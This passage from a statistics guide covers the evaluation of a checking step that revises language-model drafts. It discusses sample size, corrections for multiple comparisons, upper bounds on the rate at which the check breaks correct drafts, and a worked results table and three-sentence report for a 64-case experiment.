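The second row could describe a set of drafts, 80% of them correct, and a check with a recovery rate of 50% and a harm rate of 2.5%. This check improves accuracy by eight percentage points, but a test with 50 cases would probably miss the improvement.

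A test needs more cases when most drafts are already correct. If 95% of drafts are correct, a check that fixes half the errors corrects only 2.5% of all drafts. In a test of 100 drafts, that is two or three fixes, too few to reach statistical significance even if the check introduces no errors.

If the evaluator has added wrong drafts to measure the recovery rate, the p-value for the net change applies only to that artificial mix. A test with enough power to detect a net change may still measure the harm rate imprecisely. For example, a test with 78 cases can detect a 10% improvement, but if 80% of the drafts are correct and checking makes none of them wrong, the test can only rule out a harm rate above about 5%.

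### Several outcomes and inconclusive differences

An evaluator may test a check on accuracy, support, harm, length and cost. If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The evaluator can avoid this by naming one main outcome in advance. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting information, names one McNemar comparison as primary and describes all the others as exploratory.

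If several outcomes matter equally, Holm's method corrects for the number of tests. With four tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three and so on, and raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. Kwon's two lowest uncorrected values, 0.017 and 0.019, both become 0.068, so neither comparison would have remained significant even without the correction for clustering.

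A report should give an upper bound on the harm rate, whichever outcome is primary. A non-significant result for harm doesn't show that a check is safe, because a small test can easily miss a serious problem. If one check breaks 4 of 50 correct drafts and another breaks none of the same 50, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.125, even though the first check broke 8% of the correct drafts.

*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) reports a similar case from testing a second pass on GPQA. Of the 198 questions implied by the published accuracies, 4 were answered correctly only in one condition and 10 only in the other (p = 0.181). The Bonett–Price interval for the difference in accuracy is −6.9 to +0.9 points. This doesn't establish that the conditions are equivalent, because the condition with 4 such questions could be almost seven points less accurate.

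To show that a check is safe enough, the evaluator has to set the highest acceptable harm rate in advance and show that the upper bound is below it. If the limit is 1%, the 54 correct drafts in Bronder's experiment are far too few, even though none of them became wrong.

None of these calculations corrects for scoring errors. Arawjo found that significance tests on a language model's uncorrected scores can produce false findings even when the model agrees closely with human raters. The recommended correction, prediction-powered inference, estimates the scorer's bias from a random sample that people have also labeled. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels and 50 scored cases to apply this correction.

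### A model results table

The next table reports Bronder's 64-case experiment in a form evaluators can adapt. Intervals are two-sided, and "at least" and "at most" mark one-sided bounds. All are at the 95% level.

| Result | Count | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the check | 54 of 64 | 84.4% | 73.6% to 91.3% |
| Correct after the check | 64 of 64 | 100% | 94.3% to 100% |
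| Fixes | 10 | | |
| Correct-to-wrong changes | 0 | | |
| Net error reduction | 10 of 64 | 15.6% | 7.8% to 26.9%; exact McNemar p = 0.002 |
| Recovery rate, R | 10 of 10 | 100% | At least 74.1% |
| Harm rate, H | 0 of 54 | 0% | At most 5.4% |
| Harm among correct drafts the check acted on | 0 of 11 | 0% | At most 23.8% |
| Additional work | 21 lookups and 21 model turns | | |

If several cases come from the same prompt, document or answer, the table should also give the number of distinct sources, and the uncertainty should be based on that number. If the check withholds answers, the table should include another row for them and state the rule used to score them.

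A three-sentence report of the same experiment could read:

"The check corrected all 10 wrong drafts and introduced no errors into the 54 correct ones, lowering the error rate by 15.6 percentage points (95% interval: 7.8 to 26.9; exact McNemar p = 0.002). The true rate at which it makes correct drafts wrong could still be as high as 5.4% among all correct drafts and 23.8% among the correct drafts it acted on (one-sided 95% bounds). The test used one model, artificial tables and a lookup that always returned the true value, and it did not measure how often the check would intervene unnecessarily in ordinary use."
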